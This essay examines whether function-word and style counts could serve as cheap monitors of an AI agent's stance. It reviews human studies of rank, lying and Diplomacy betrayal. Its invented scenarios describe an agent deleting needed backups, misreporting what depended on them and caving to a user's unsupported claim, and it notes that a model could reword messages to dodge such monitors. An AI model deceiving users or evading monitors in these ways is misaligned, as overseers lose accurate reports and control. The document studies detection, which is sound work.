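# Function words and writing style as low-cost signals of an AI agent's stance

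## Function words, stance and the idea of monitoring an agent by its style

Function words are the pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs that hold a sentence together. Content words, mostly nouns, main verbs and adjectives, carry what the sentence is about. In "she put it on the table", "put" and "table" are content words and the rest are function words. Psychologists became interested in function words because their use seemed to vary with the speaker. Walter Weintraub, a physician, spent a decade counting everyday words by hand in political speeches and medical interviews, and noticed that the use of "I", "me" and "my" was linked to depression, as Tausczik and Pennebaker recount in *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (2010).

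An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, writing messages and issuing commands to other software. Some agents do damage as they work, and the people who run them would like a warning. Stance is the position someone takes towards a claim, a person or a task. If people's small function words reflect their stance, an agent's may too, and a very simple program could count them. Most of the evidence for this idea is about people.

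English has few function words but uses them constantly. Chung and Pennebaker (2007), in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, put the number below 400, out of a vocabulary of well over 100,000 words, and say they make up more than half of daily speech. Tausczik and Pennebaker give figures of about 500 words and 55 percent, presumably because it isn't clear exactly which words belong in the category. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive of 67 million words, the twenty most common words were all function words, and the top ten made up about 22 percent of the text. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of text, apart from any effect of the writer's attitude. "I" made up 1.04 percent of the words in published work such as novels and newspapers, but 5.75 percent, over five times as much, in essays that people wrote about emotional events.

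### From a message to percentages

The standard tool for this kind of counting is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which James Pennebaker and Martha Francis began developing in the early 1990s. LIWC looks up each word of a text in a dictionary that assigns words to categories, adds one to the total for every category that contains the word, and then divides each total by the number of words in the text. A word can belong to several categories. For example, "it" counts as a function word, a pronoun and an impersonal pronoun.

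In an invented example, a user asks an agent to clear some disk space, and the agent replies, "You know the system and I do not. I will delete the old backups now, but I think they may still be in daily use." The message has 25 words, so each word is 4% of the total.

| Category | Words in the message | Count | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | you, I, I, I, they | 5 | 20% |
| First-person singular only | I, I, I | 3 | 12% |
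| Auxiliary verbs | do, will, may, be | 4 | 16% |
| Articles | the, the | 2 | 8% |
| Conjunctions | and, but | 2 | 8% |
| Prepositions | in | 1 | 4% |
| Negations | not | 1 | 4% |
| All function words | | 15 | 60% |

(The real dictionary is finer than this hand count and may sort a few words differently, adverbs such as "now" and "still" among them.)

If the message said "I will not delete" instead of "I will delete", the agent would do the opposite, but the share of "I" would fall only from 12 percent to 11.5. The share of negations would rise from 4 percent to 7.7, but adding a "not" anywhere else in the message would raise it just as much. Word counting measures only how often certain kinds of word appear, not what the sentence asserts.

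The method also needs a lot of words. In Gulf News' *I you we 9 ways your pronoun use reveals who you are*, Pennebaker calls a rise from three percent "I" words to five an "unbelievably big jump", though one that no human ear would catch. If each word were an independent draw and the writer's true rate of "I" were 3 percent, the standard error of the measured rate in a text of n words would be √(0.03 × 0.97 / n), which is 3.4 percentage points at 25 words, 1.7 at 100 and 0.5 at 1,000. A two-point jump would therefore be hard to tell from noise in a short message but fairly plain in a thousand words. Real words come in clumps, which probably makes the error larger. LIWC's *How It Works* also recommends some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words.

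Individual words can also mislead. The dictionary files "mad" under anger, so "he's mad for her" scores as angry. The defence of LIWC is that a happy writer will use other happy words too, and that the errors average out over a long text. Hunter and Grant make a more basic objection in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*. They argue that the software tries to analyse form and function in one automatic step. It assigns a word a psychological meaning, whereas a linguist would first ask how the word is used in the sentence.

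The current version, LIWC-22, adds four summary scores that combine several categories. They run from 1 to 99 and are percentiles, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80 percent of the words were of some kind. The guide that LIWC publishes for its users explains what each should measure:

- Analytic thinking is the degree to which the wording suggests formal, logical and hierarchical thought, as against a more intuitive and personal manner.
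- Clout is the relative status, confidence or leadership that a person displays.
- Authenticity is how spontaneous and unfiltered the language is.
- Tone sets positive words against negative ones, and anything below 50 leans negative.

Two of these look suited to monitoring an agent. Low clout could indicate that the agent is giving way, and low authenticity that it is lying, though honest agents would probably score low on authenticity too. The authenticity score grew out of experiments in which people lied or told the truth on instruction, but its makers now say that it has less to do with deception than with self-monitoring, and that speeches written in advance score low. A language model's polished, careful reply to a customer resembles a prepared speech in many ways.

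### Why small words might give a speaker away

The psychological hypothesis starts from the idea that people pay more attention to their topics than to their function words. Someone with a secret can choose not to mention it, but hardly anyone deliberately chooses articles. Chung and Pennebaker write that in daily conversation we have "virtually no control or memory" over how and when function words appear. Articles made up 6.6 percent of their chapter, against 4.0 percent of normal speech, and few readers would have noticed. If a state of mind alters these words, the speaker would therefore struggle to hide the change. Skillicorn and Lamb (2013), in *Extending Textual Models of Deception to Interrogation Settings*, use the verb "leak" to describe how such changes reveal the speaker's state of mind.

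Tausczik and Pennebaker compare pronouns to a person's gaze because both follow attention. People in physical or emotional pain attend to themselves and say "I" more, as do people who fill in a questionnaire in front of a mirror. An observer can use pronouns to infer what the speaker was attending to, and from that the reason, without the words having to encode a hidden message.

Working backwards from function words to stance is the weak part of the method, as the psychologists who proposed it acknowledge. Chung and Pennebaker describe the links between function words and social processes as correlational, and say they have not ruled out changes in the speaker's goals or setting as the cause. They do think specific outside factors are unlikely to explain results from such a wide range of texts. Tausczik and Pennebaker call computerized measures of language "still quite crude".

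The argument from attention doesn't clearly apply to language models. People produce function words such as "the" quickly and without noticing. A model produces "the" by the same computation as "backups", one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nobody has shown that it has less control over function words. These words might still carry a signal, because models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. If certain function words accompany deference or evasion in that writing, a model that produces deferential or evasive text may reproduce them too. But this gives no reason to think the signal is hard to suppress, as the argument from attention does for people. Later training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, also pushes everything the model writes toward one style. So we need experiments, rather than a theory about people, to determine whether an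 agent's function words reveal its stance.

### Pronouns and rank

The human finding closest to deference concerns social rank. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies of small groups, in which people of higher rank attended more to others and people of lower rank attended more to themselves. According to Tausczik and Pennebaker, using "we" predicted higher status in all five studies, and using "I" predicted lower status in four. Some studies relied on existing titles to establish status, while others used partners' ratings or had the experimenters assign it. The studies with assigned status matter most, because the pronoun differences appeared after the researchers had set the ranks. That makes it hard to argue that people who say "we" simply get promoted.

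In an older experiment, Sexton and Helmreich recorded three-person crews, each made up of a captain and two lieutenants of different grades, during a series of simulated flights. Higher-ranking members said "we" more often and asked fewer questions. But crews that said "we" more often and asked more questions in the early flights later performed better as teams. The same two counts were therefore related to rank within a crew and to teamwork across crews.

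In *Power through 'Us'*, Steffens and Haslam (2013) analysed the campaign speeches of candidates for prime minister in all 43 Australian federal elections since 1901 and found that winners used "we" and "us" more than losers. This finding is about winning followers, which is different from holding rank.

"I" is the less reliable of the two markers. *Emotions under Discussion*, which compares Wikipedia's administrators with its ordinary editors, describes the evidence on "I" as mixed, because one can as easily read the word as a sign of power. "We" can also mislead, because speakers sometimes use it to mean only their listeners, as when a professor tells graduate students that "we" need to analyse the data.

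An AI assistant ranks below its user in every conversation. If its pronouns reflect that rank, they do so equally whether it is working well or causing damage, so counting them wouldn't help anyone detect the damage. A useful count would have to change when the agent's stance changed but its rank did not, and the rank studies did not look for that.

### Deference, deception and capitulation

Three stances matter for an agent's safety: deference, deception and capitulation. An agent defers when it gives another party's view or wish more weight than the reasons for it warrant. It deceives when it tries to make someone believe what it takes to be false. It capitulates when it abandons a position under pressure without having received a good reason. These stances are easy to confuse, so this section uses the backups example for all three.

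The invented message is an example of deference. The agent has reason to think the backups are in use, but it deletes them anyway because the user knows the system. It doesn't ask the one question that would have settled the matter.

As an example of deception, suppose the agent deletes the backups, sees in an error log that a payroll job was reading them, and then tells the user that nothing depended on them. The agent is trying to make the user believe something false, and it has not given in to anyone.

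Capitulation needs a longer conversation than plain deference, because the agent must first take a position and then abandon it under pressure. For example, an agent reports that the payroll job reads the backups every night, and declines to delete them. The user replies, without evidence, that the job does not read them, and tells the agent to proceed. The agent agrees that it must have been mistaken and deletes the backups. An observer can at least compare the agent's messages before and after the pressure, whereas deference can be present from the first word. If the agent still concludes in its private reasoning that the payroll job needs the files but tells the user otherwise, it is both capitulating and deceiving.

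The payroll job can also fail when none of these stances is present. Suppose the agent checks a log that is a month out of date, concludes in good faith that the backups are idle, says so, and deletes them. A perfect detector of all three stances would flag nothing. A stance can also be harmless, as when an agent defers to its user about the colour of a chart. Stance is therefore at most a risk factor for damage, and monitoring it can't replace monitoring the agent's actions.

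### What a monitor can read, and at what cost

A monitor is a procedure that scores an agent's output and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its input is the trajectory, the full record of a run. A trajectory typically includes the agent's messages to users and other agents, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results, and its written reasoning if the developer records it.

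Function words are unevenly spread across this record. Messages and reasoning are ordinary prose and full of them, but a tool call that deletes a directory may contain only a command and a file path, with no pronouns or articles. Harmful acts usually occur in this part of the record, so a monitor that counts function words has to rely on the prose nearby. Tool results would distort the counts because they contain other people's words. An agent that had just opened a web page written in the first person would appear more self-focused unless the monitor removed the page's text before counting.

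Counting words is appealing because it is cheap. Pennebaker's group wrote LIWC after trying human judges on essays about emotional upheavals. The judges were slow and expensive, disagreed on most of the qualities they rated, and became depressed from reading sad stories. Skillicorn and Lamb recommend automatic text analysis for similar reasons, calling it "practical and cheap".

Today the alternative to a human judge is a second language model that reads and rates the transcript, which is also far more expensive than counting function words. Looking a word up in a table takes a handful of machine operations. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads, so a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations to read a single short word. A company could count the function words in every message of every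 agent it runs for a negligible amount of money. The larger expense would be paying people to investigate the alarms, and that depends on how often the alarms are wrong.

### Four conditions for a useful signal

A count of style features can justify an alarm only if four conditions are met: the stance shows in the style, the sign is specific to that stance, it appears before the agent acts, and it still holds when the model changes. No published study appears to have tested all four on the same agent runs, so the evidence is piecemeal, and much of it comes from studies of people.

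The least demanding of these questions is whether stance shows in style at all, and the rank studies give fairly good evidence that it does for people, on average. However, two groups can differ reliably in their use of "we" and still overlap so much that the count is weak evidence about any one member. An agent can also take a stance without putting it into prose, for example by complying with a bad instruction using only a bare command, which leaves no style to measure.

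Specificity is much harder, because many different things affect how often people use the same few words. People use "I" more when they are in pain, depressed, low in status or in a room with a mirror. In the experiment that *Does It Matter What I Say?* describes, ostracised people also used more first-person singular pronouns than a control group (z = 2.07, p = 0.019), while the people ostracising them used fewer. A monitor that detected a rise in "I" could not identify which of these caused it. Composite scores have the same problem. In *Contents of Hopes and Duties*, participants who wrote about pursuing a duty scored higher on clout than those who wrote about pursuing a hope. The study attributes this to duties involving other people, with status probably playing little part.

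Nearly everything an agent writes is a reply to somebody, and Skillicorn and Lamb point out that a question shapes its answer. For example, "Did you…?" almost forces an "I" or a "we" in reply. In testimony to a Canadian corruption inquiry, the people whom analysts had reason to suspect used "I" more, whereas the standard model of lying, which was built on free-standing statements, predicts that liars use it less. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knew for certain who had lied. Speakers also drift towards each other's style without meaning to, so this is another way the user's wording can affect the agent's word counts.

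A warning sign must also appear early enough for someone to act on it. The interval between the alarm and the harmful act is the lead time. *Language Left Behind on Social Media* (Seraj, Blackburn and Pennebaker, 2021) examined just over a million posts by 6,803 Reddit users who had written about a breakup. Their use of "I" and "we" rose and their analytic thinking fell three months before the breakup, even in posts to groups that had nothing to do with relationships. But everyone in the sample did break up, so the study does not show how many contented couples' language changes in the same way. Changes in language can also follow events. *Language as a Marker of CEO Transition and Company Performance* (Kacewicz, 2013) analysed what chief executives at 215 companies said on conference calls, and found that their language predicted company performance and that performance predicted their language.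 A marker like this may only reflect past performance.

An agent's run lasts days at most, and often minutes, which leaves little time to collect enough text to measure its style. A reliable rate of "I" takes roughly a thousand words. An agent that writes forty words between commands will have issued about 25 commands by then, and any of them could have been the deletion a monitor was meant to catch.

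The last requirement, that the sign survive changes in the model, has no close parallel in the human studies. Tausczik and Pennebaker warn that many of their findings may not hold for other groups or settings, because so much of the data comes from American college students, but those students' personalities did not change abruptly the way an agent's can. A developer replaces the underlying model every few months, and an operator can change how it writes with a single line of instructions, such as a request to be brief or to avoid the first person. A threshold tuned on one model's habits may then trigger constantly on its successor, or never. Some models may also adapt to being watched. A model that learns that pronouns give it away may be able to rewrite a message before sending it, whereas a person has to catch each pronoun in mid-sentence.

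## Human liars: what word counts found and how accurately

Psychologists can study deception in a laboratory by instructing people to lie, so they know which statements are false. In *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) did this with five samples of American students, collecting 568 texts from 287 people. In three samples, students gave their real view of abortion and also argued for the opposite view as if they held it. One of these groups spoke on video, one typed and one wrote by hand. Students in the fourth sample talked on video about two people they liked and two they disliked, and faked the opposite feeling for one of each. In the fifth, a mock crime, half of the students took a dollar bill from a book, as instructed, and then every student denied the theft to an interrogator.

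### What liars should do, and what they did

The researchers expected three differences. Liars would say "I", "me" and "my" less, because saying "I" takes ownership of a statement, and liars may want to distance themselves from it or may lack personal experience to describe. They would use more negative emotion words, such as "hate" and "worthless", because they felt guilty about the lie or the topic. Their stories would be simpler, because inventing a story takes mental effort.

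Newman and colleagues measured simplicity by counting exclusive words and motion verbs. Exclusive words, such as "but", "except" and "without", separate what belongs in a story from what doesn't. This is hard for someone making the story up, so liars should use fewer of them. Motion verbs, such as "walk" and "go", are easy to string together, so liars should use more. Of all these signs, only the pronouns and exclusive words are mostly function words.

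The researchers used LIWC to count 29 categories of words in each text, leaving out categories that mostly reflect the topic, such as religion. They then used logistic regression, which gives each category a weight, adds up the weighted counts and uses the total to classify the text as truthful or deceptive. To see whether the signs held on new data, they fitted the weights on four samples and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every sample. The table below gives the accuracy, where guessing would score 50 percent, and the effect sizes for "I" words and exclusive words. The effect size d is the difference between truth-tellers' and liars' use of the words, in standard deviations, and is positive when truth-tellers used them more.

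| Sample | Texts | Words per text | Accuracy | d, "I" words | d, exclusive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, on video | 202 | 124 | 59% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Abortion, typed | 88 | 290 | 59% | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Abortion, handwritten | 110 | 170 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Feelings about people | 108 | 529 | 53% | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mock crime | 60 | 156 | 48% | −0.24 | 0.30 |

The abstract gives different figures, 61 percent overall and 67 percent when the topic was constant. These come from a final equation that the researchers fitted to all five samples at once and then scored on the same texts, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The accuracies in the table, weighted by the number of texts, average about 58 percent.

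Even 58 percent probably overstates the equation's accuracy, because whenever it was tested on an abortion sample, the data used to set its weights included two other abortion samples. Only the last two rows test the equation on a topic absent from that data, and there it did no better than guessing.

The final equation used five categories. As predicted, liars said "I" less, used fewer exclusive words, and used more motion verbs and negative emotion words. They also used fewer third-person pronouns such as "she" and "they", which the researchers had not expected. In the mock crime, however, liars said "I" slightly more than truth-tellers.

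Human judges did worse than the equations on the 400 abortion texts. The judges were right 52 percent of the time and believed 71 percent of the lies, while equations fitted to other samples averaged about 61 percent accuracy. So counting words detected something that untrained readers missed, at least when the subject was abortion.

### Lies told in conversation

Most of Newman's students delivered a monologue, but an agent usually writes to someone who replies. In *On Lying and Being Lied To*, Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) studied lies in typed conversation. They analysed 33 pairs of students who didn't know each other and chatted from separate rooms about four topics, such as a recent mistake or the most significant person in their life. One student in each pair had a sheet with asterisks marking two topics to lie about, and the other student didn't know this. One transcript per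 person per topic makes 264, though the abstract gives 242.

Participants wrote more when they lied, about 156 words per topic compared with 125 when they were honest. They also used more third-person pronouns (3.3 percent of their words compared with 2.4) and more words about the senses, such as "see" and "touch". The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Sign | Liars in Newman and colleagues | Liars in Hancock and colleagues |
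|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | Fewer | Fewer, but just short of significance (p = 0.06) |
| Third-person pronouns | Fewer | More |
| Negative emotion words | More | No difference |
| Exclusive words | Fewer | No difference |
| Motion verbs | More | Not measured |
| Words about the senses | Fewer, in one equation of five | More |
| Total words | Not a predictor | More |

The two studies agree only on the drop in "I", and only weakly. Newman and colleagues suspected that their odd result for third-person pronouns came from the topic, abortion, which is hard to discuss without mentioning women, whether as "she" or as "my sister". Hancock and colleagues suggest that liars write at length when nobody can check what they say and briefly when somebody can. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that the signs depend on the situation as well as on the lie.

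The experimenters motivated half of the liars by telling them that skill at lying predicts success in life. Those students used fewer causal words such as "because" when they lied (0.9 percent against 1.4), presumably to avoid committing to explanations that could expose them. The other liars showed no such change.

The liars' partners also changed how they wrote, although they did not know that anyone was lying. They wrote more when they were being lied to, and they asked more questions when the liar was unmotivated. Their use of "I" fell from 8.4 percent to 7.4, while the liars' fell from 7.9 to 7.1. Because the partners' drop was slightly larger, a monitor that looked for a drop in "I" would have had slightly more reason to flag them than the liars.

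Hancock and colleagues also built one classifier from the liars' words and another from their partners' words, and each was right 66.7 percent of the time. Both figures overstate accuracy, as Newman's 61 percent does, because the researchers chose word categories that had differed in the same conversations. It is still striking that the partners' style revealed lies as well as the liars' style did. The partners themselves couldn't use these cues, and detected lies 53.5 percent of the time.

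### What larger reviews found

In 2003, the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 158 possible cues to deception. Most had no reliable link with lying. The meta-analysis included 12 estimates for references to oneself. Newman and colleagues report that their average effect was 0.01, which is close to zero, while individual estimates ranged from −0.91 to +0.86.

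Newman and colleagues objected that some of the 12 studies had counted the word "I", while others had counted sentences in which the speaker was the subject. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain much of the spread, because the effect for "I" ranged from −0.24 to 0.85 even across their own five samples, which used one program and one definition.

The most extensive recent review is by Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, a doctoral thesis that covers 248 papers and 5,148 trained models. When Hauch and colleagues pooled 44 studies in 2015, researchers mostly counted words with dictionaries such as LIWC. Since about 2018 they have moved towards embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers. The review records how researchers tested their models and leaves the average accuracy to later work. Its findings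 give good reason to distrust any such average:

- Researchers tested only 18 percent of the models on a different dataset from the one used for training.
- In only 14 percent of the papers could the researchers fully verify which statements were true.
- A quarter of the papers used the same collection of hotel reviews. Its honest reviews came from the travel site Tripadvisor, and its fake ones from people paid small sums to invent them.

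A classifier can do well on the hotel reviews without detecting lies. The paid writers had probably never stayed in an expensive Chicago hotel, so the classifier may only be distinguishing guests from non-guests, or one website from another. Loconte cites an experiment by Soldner and colleagues in which confounds of this kind inflated performance by 25 to 46 percent.

Loconte's experiments show the same weakness. He and his colleagues trained a language model further on true and false opinions, memories and plans. It reached 79 percent accuracy but fell to chance on a dataset it had not trained on. Another experiment used 2,088 statements, some with embedded lies, which are false details in a mostly true account. The best model reached 64 percent accuracy. An agent's lie would often take this form, for example a long, otherwise accurate report on a clean-up job with one false sentence about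 what depended on the backups.

### How weak signs add up

Each sign is weak on its own, but classifiers that combine them sometimes do moderately well, and simple statistics explain why. Suppose that liars' and truth-tellers' counts follow bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart, and that half of the statements are lies. The most accurate rule puts the threshold midway between the averages and classifies a statement correctly with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

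The average effect for "I" in Newman's samples was 0.36, which gives 57 percent accuracy. The effect for exclusive words was 0.54, which gives 61 percent. The other three signs had effects of 0.15 to 0.20 and would each give 53 or 54 percent.

If the signs are independent, their effects combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the joint effect is D = √(d₁² + d₂² + …). For the five signs this is

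√(0.36² + 0.54² + 0.16² + 0.15² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.71,

which gives an accuracy of about 64 percent. The final equation actually reached 61 percent, and one would expect some shortfall because the signs overlap. Exclusive words do most of the work, and the three weakest signs together add only about one percentage point.

Combining more signs improves accuracy slowly. A meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, which Loconte describes, estimated that an ideal combination of cues could detect deception with about 68 percent accuracy. Reaching that accuracy would take about 22 independent signs of size 0.2, and independent signs are hard to find when they all come from the same few hundred words. The formula also assumes that every effect keeps its direction from one setting to the next, but the effect for "I" changed direction between settings.

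Accuracy at this level is a poor basis for an alarm, because most statements are honest. Newman's final equation caught 59 percent of lies and wrongly flagged 38 percent of true statements. If 10 of 1,000 statements were lies, it would flag about 382 statements, of which 6 would be lies and 376 would be true statements that someone would have to investigate.

### The doubt that there is anything to detect

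Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, argue that the earlier successes may mostly be artifacts of how researchers collected their data. To separate lying from factual error, they defined a text as deceptive when it contradicts what its author believes. By this definition, someone who believes that camels store water in their humps but argues that they store fat is lying, even though the claim is true.

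They built three collections on this principle, with 1,031 German texts, 968 German texts and 804 English texts. For the first, participants argued for a given claim and reported their own belief afterwards, so they may have talked themselves into the claim. For the other two, each participant first picked the statement they believed most strongly out of ten, confirmed the choice and gave reasons, then wrote one argument for it and one against it. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum.

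They then checked dozens of features from the literature, including LIWC categories, readability scores and text length. None had a statistically significant correlation with lying in any of the three collections, and the largest correlations were around 0.09.

Newman's average effect for "I" corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. In the English collection the estimate was −0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.02. The sample was large enough that an effect the size of Newman's would very likely have shown up. The same holds for exclusive words and for both German collections.

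Classifiers did no better. On the English texts, four kinds of classifier trained on the features scored 50 to 52 percent, and a language model fine-tuned on the raw text scored 48. Four larger language models, prompted to judge the texts, scored 50 to 52 percent. They labeled nearly every text honest, and one detected 2 percent of the lies. GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did not do substantially better, although both are far behind the models of late 2026.

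The same methods worked on some older datasets, so the researchers had not simply built bad classifiers. On 2,500 opinions about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, the trained classifiers scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Honest writers in that dataset used "I" more, with a correlation of 0.30, as Newman's honest students did when they wrote about abortion. But the useful signs changed from one dataset to the next. For example, LIWC's authenticity score was higher for the honest opinions, but very slightly higher for the lies in a collection of single sentences on any topic.

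Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to particular datasets. They note that two collections of opinions gathered in similar ways showed similar signs of lying, and that these signs weakened or reversed in other datasets. The hotel reviews fit this conclusion, as do Newman's equations, which worked on abortion but failed on the other two topics.

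### What defenders of the method can say

The simplest reply is that these lies were unusual. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the participants had little at stake and that everyone was trying to persuade. A fluent argument may read the same whether or not its writer believes it.

Persuasion can't be the whole explanation. Newman's group also urged its students to be as persuasive as they could, and the abortion texts still differed. The topic seems a likelier cause. People naturally say "I" when they explain their own view of abortion and may avoid it when they fake one, but they don't need it to explain a camel's hump. If this is right, the drop in "I" shows that someone is disowning a personal attitude, and we shouldn't expect it in lies about facts.

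Defenders can also say that people lie differently when they have something to lose, which may well be true, but clean evidence is scarce. A widely used collection has 121 transcripts from public trials. According to Loconte, its makers labelled clips of defendants as deceptive and clips of witnesses as truthful, so a classifier could score well by learning how defendants talk. Liars outside the laboratory can now also have a language model reword their statements.

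The most defensible claim for word counts is that they can detect lies in one fixed setting after training on lies from that setting. Most of the evidence here is compatible with that. Newman's equations beat chance on abortion texts when the training data included other abortion texts, and Loconte's 79 percent came from kinds of statement that were in the model's training data. Someone must first collect many known lies of the right kind, which an investigator with a single suspect can't do, though a company that runs the same agent on similar tasks thousands of times perhaps could.

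### A hypothesis about language models

We can't assume that any of the three explanations for these signs applies to a language model. We don't know whether a model has anything like guilt, or a wish to distance itself from a false statement. Making up a consistent story may take it some extra computation, but nobody has shown that this would make it use fewer exclusive words, such as "except" and "without". The human results therefore suggest, but provide very little evidence for, the hypothesis that an agent uses fewer "I" words and fewer exclusive words when it gives a false account of its own work than when it gives a true account of similar work. Researchers can test this directly on models that they allow to deceive.

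Exclusive words look like the better candidate. An agent honestly reporting a job that partly failed will write that all the files copied except two, or that the tests ran but one crashed. An agent falsely reporting success leaves the exceptions out. But an honest report of complete success has no exceptions either, so a count that separates false reports from honest reports of failure may only measure how cheerful the reports sound. The proper test is to compare false claims of success with true ones.

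It is unclear whether a lying agent would say "I" more or less often. The closest human parallel to an agent that denies deleting something is the mock crime, in which students denied taking a dollar. The liars there said "I" slightly more often than the truth-tellers, and the equation was 48 percent accurate.

The human studies also suggest how to run such a test. Researchers should try the classifier on tasks that played no part in its training, and report how many alarms would be false at a realistic rate of lying. They should count the user's words as well as the agent's, since the partners in Hancock's study changed their style even though they weren't lying. They can also check many of the agent's statements against the log of its commands, which often shows what it did, whereas researchers who study people have to trust that a participant lied when asked to.

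## Betrayal in Diplomacy: language that changed before the act

Online games of Diplomacy record what players wrote before they did harm and give a clear date for the harmful act. These records make it possible to measure lead time, which is how long before the act the language changed. The studies of liars can't measure it because they compared finished statements.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and try to capture territory. Every season, the players negotiate, mostly in private messages, and then all submit their orders at once. The larger force wins a battle, with no dice involved. Players can use their units to support each other's, so they need allies, but they often attack those allies later.

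*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the messages between two allies showed that one was about to attack the other. The data came from 249 games on two websites, with about 145,000 messages. The average season took nine days.

### Finding betrayals and matching them

The researchers defined friendship and betrayal by the players' orders, which a computer can read. Supporting another player's unit counted as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting that player's enemy counted as hostile. A stable friendship lasted at least three seasons and included at least two consecutive acts of support, with each player helping the other. A betrayal was a stable friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first.

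In the slides for their talk, Niculae and colleagues count 250 betrayals. They matched each one with a friendship in which neither player ever attacked the other, pairing friendships that had lasted about as long and were at a similar point in the game. The resulting dataset has 9,660 messages, with an average of 59 words. Matching on length matters because a two-season friendship had a 35 percent chance of ending, compared with 23 percent for one of ten seasons or more. Without it, a program could have scored well just by recognising how new allies write.

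The analysis used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating and the betrayer had good reason to seem friendly. In one example, Germany proposed a detailed joint campaign and offered Austria support. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", thanked Germany, and then invaded German territory.

### Which player's language changed

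Few of the study's markers are function words. Trained classifiers scored sentiment and politeness, and word lists or simple rules identified most of the other markers. The closest measure to a function-word count is the number of connectives, such as "thus" and "rather", which show how an argument fits together. But the researchers excluded the seven most common connectives, including "and", "if" and "but", because they appeared in over a fifth of the messages. The study is therefore evidence about style in general more than about function words.

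| Marker | Friendship as a whole | Shortly before the betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Betrayer more positive than victim | Betrayer becomes more positive still |
| Politeness | Betrayer slightly more polite | Betrayer becomes less polite, victim more |
| Planning words | Victim uses more | Victim's use rises |
| Connectives | Betrayer uses fewer | Betrayer uses fewer, victim more |
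| Sentences per message | Betrayer writes more | Betrayer writes fewer |
| Requests | No reported difference | Victim makes more |

One of the clearest differences was that betrayers wrote a larger share of positive sentences than their victims (p = 0.008) or comparable players in lasting friendships (p = 0.001). The researchers speculate that betrayers were overcompensating for what they were about to do.

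Over the whole friendship, betrayers and victims did not differ significantly in politeness (p = 0.09), partly because the difference reversed. Betrayers were more polite than their victims until shortly before the attack, when they became less polite and their victims became more polite.

Victims used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than betrayers did (p = 0.03). A player who intends to attack has little reason to plan a shared future. But Niculae and colleagues also suggest that making many plans pressures an ally and hastens the betrayal. In that case the victim's planning would help cause the betrayal, and a monitor that detected it would not be detecting the betrayer's intention.

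The results for argument structure are harder to interpret. Players who used more connectives were less likely to betray. The fitted model's weights associate an imminent betrayal with fewer connectives from the betrayer and more from the victim. However, the paper's text describes victims as less eloquent than betrayers shortly before the attack, which is the opposite of what those weights imply.

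The team's web page, *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, reports no apparent difference between betrayer and victim four or more seasons before the attack. A season lasted nine days, so the changes in language came within roughly the last month. Before then, the betrayer may not yet have intended to betray.

The study tested about 16 markers, so about one result below p = 0.05 could be expected by chance alone. The result for planning could be due to chance, but the results for sentiment and for the number of messages, which was also unequal in friendships that ended in betrayal (p < 0.001), are too strong to dismiss that way.

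### Why compare the two players

Niculae and colleagues assumed that stable relationships are balanced, so they subtracted the victim's score on each marker from the betrayer's. This removes whatever the two players share. For example, if a war is going well, both allies may write cheerfully, so one ally's cheerfulness is a weak sign of betrayal.

Some simple statistics show when this helps. Suppose that each player's score varies between friendships with standard deviation σ, and that allies' scores have correlation r. The difference between two allies then has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)). If only the betrayer's language changes, by an amount δ, the size of the change relative to the noise is

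- δ / σ for the betrayer's own score
- δ / (σ√(2(1 − r))) for the difference.

The difference is therefore the better signal only if r is above 0.5, meaning that allies write quite alike. If the victim's language moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, the difference changes by 2δ and is the better signal for any r above −1. Politeness just before an attack fits this case, because the betrayer became less polite while the victim became more polite.

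Researcher Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil told Science News (*A few key signs betray betrayal*) that the asymmetry between the players matters, not one player's sentiment. The results support this only in part. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a friendship would end in betrayal, it kept eight features, all from the betrayer. The victim's language helped only to predict when the attack would come. For that task, the classifier gave three kinds of connective nearly opposite weights for the two players, so it was in effect measuring the difference in how the players used them.

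The evidence that lasting friendships are balanced is also weaker than it looks. Nobody betrays anyone in a lasting friendship, so the researchers assigned the roles of "betrayer" and "victim" arbitrarily. The differences between the roles would average about zero even if one player in every pair was much more positive than the other.

A monitor could compare an AI agent's language with its user's in the same way. But assistants tend to be more polite and more positive than their users, so only a change in the usual gap could be informative.

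### How well the classifier did

The researchers used a classifier to predict, from the messages in one season of a friendship, whether the friendship would end in betrayal. The data included 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. The classifier was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing that the friendship would last. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for uninformative predictions and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.14. The researchers seem to have chosen the classifier's settings on the same data splits they used to score it, so the 57 percent may be slightly too high.

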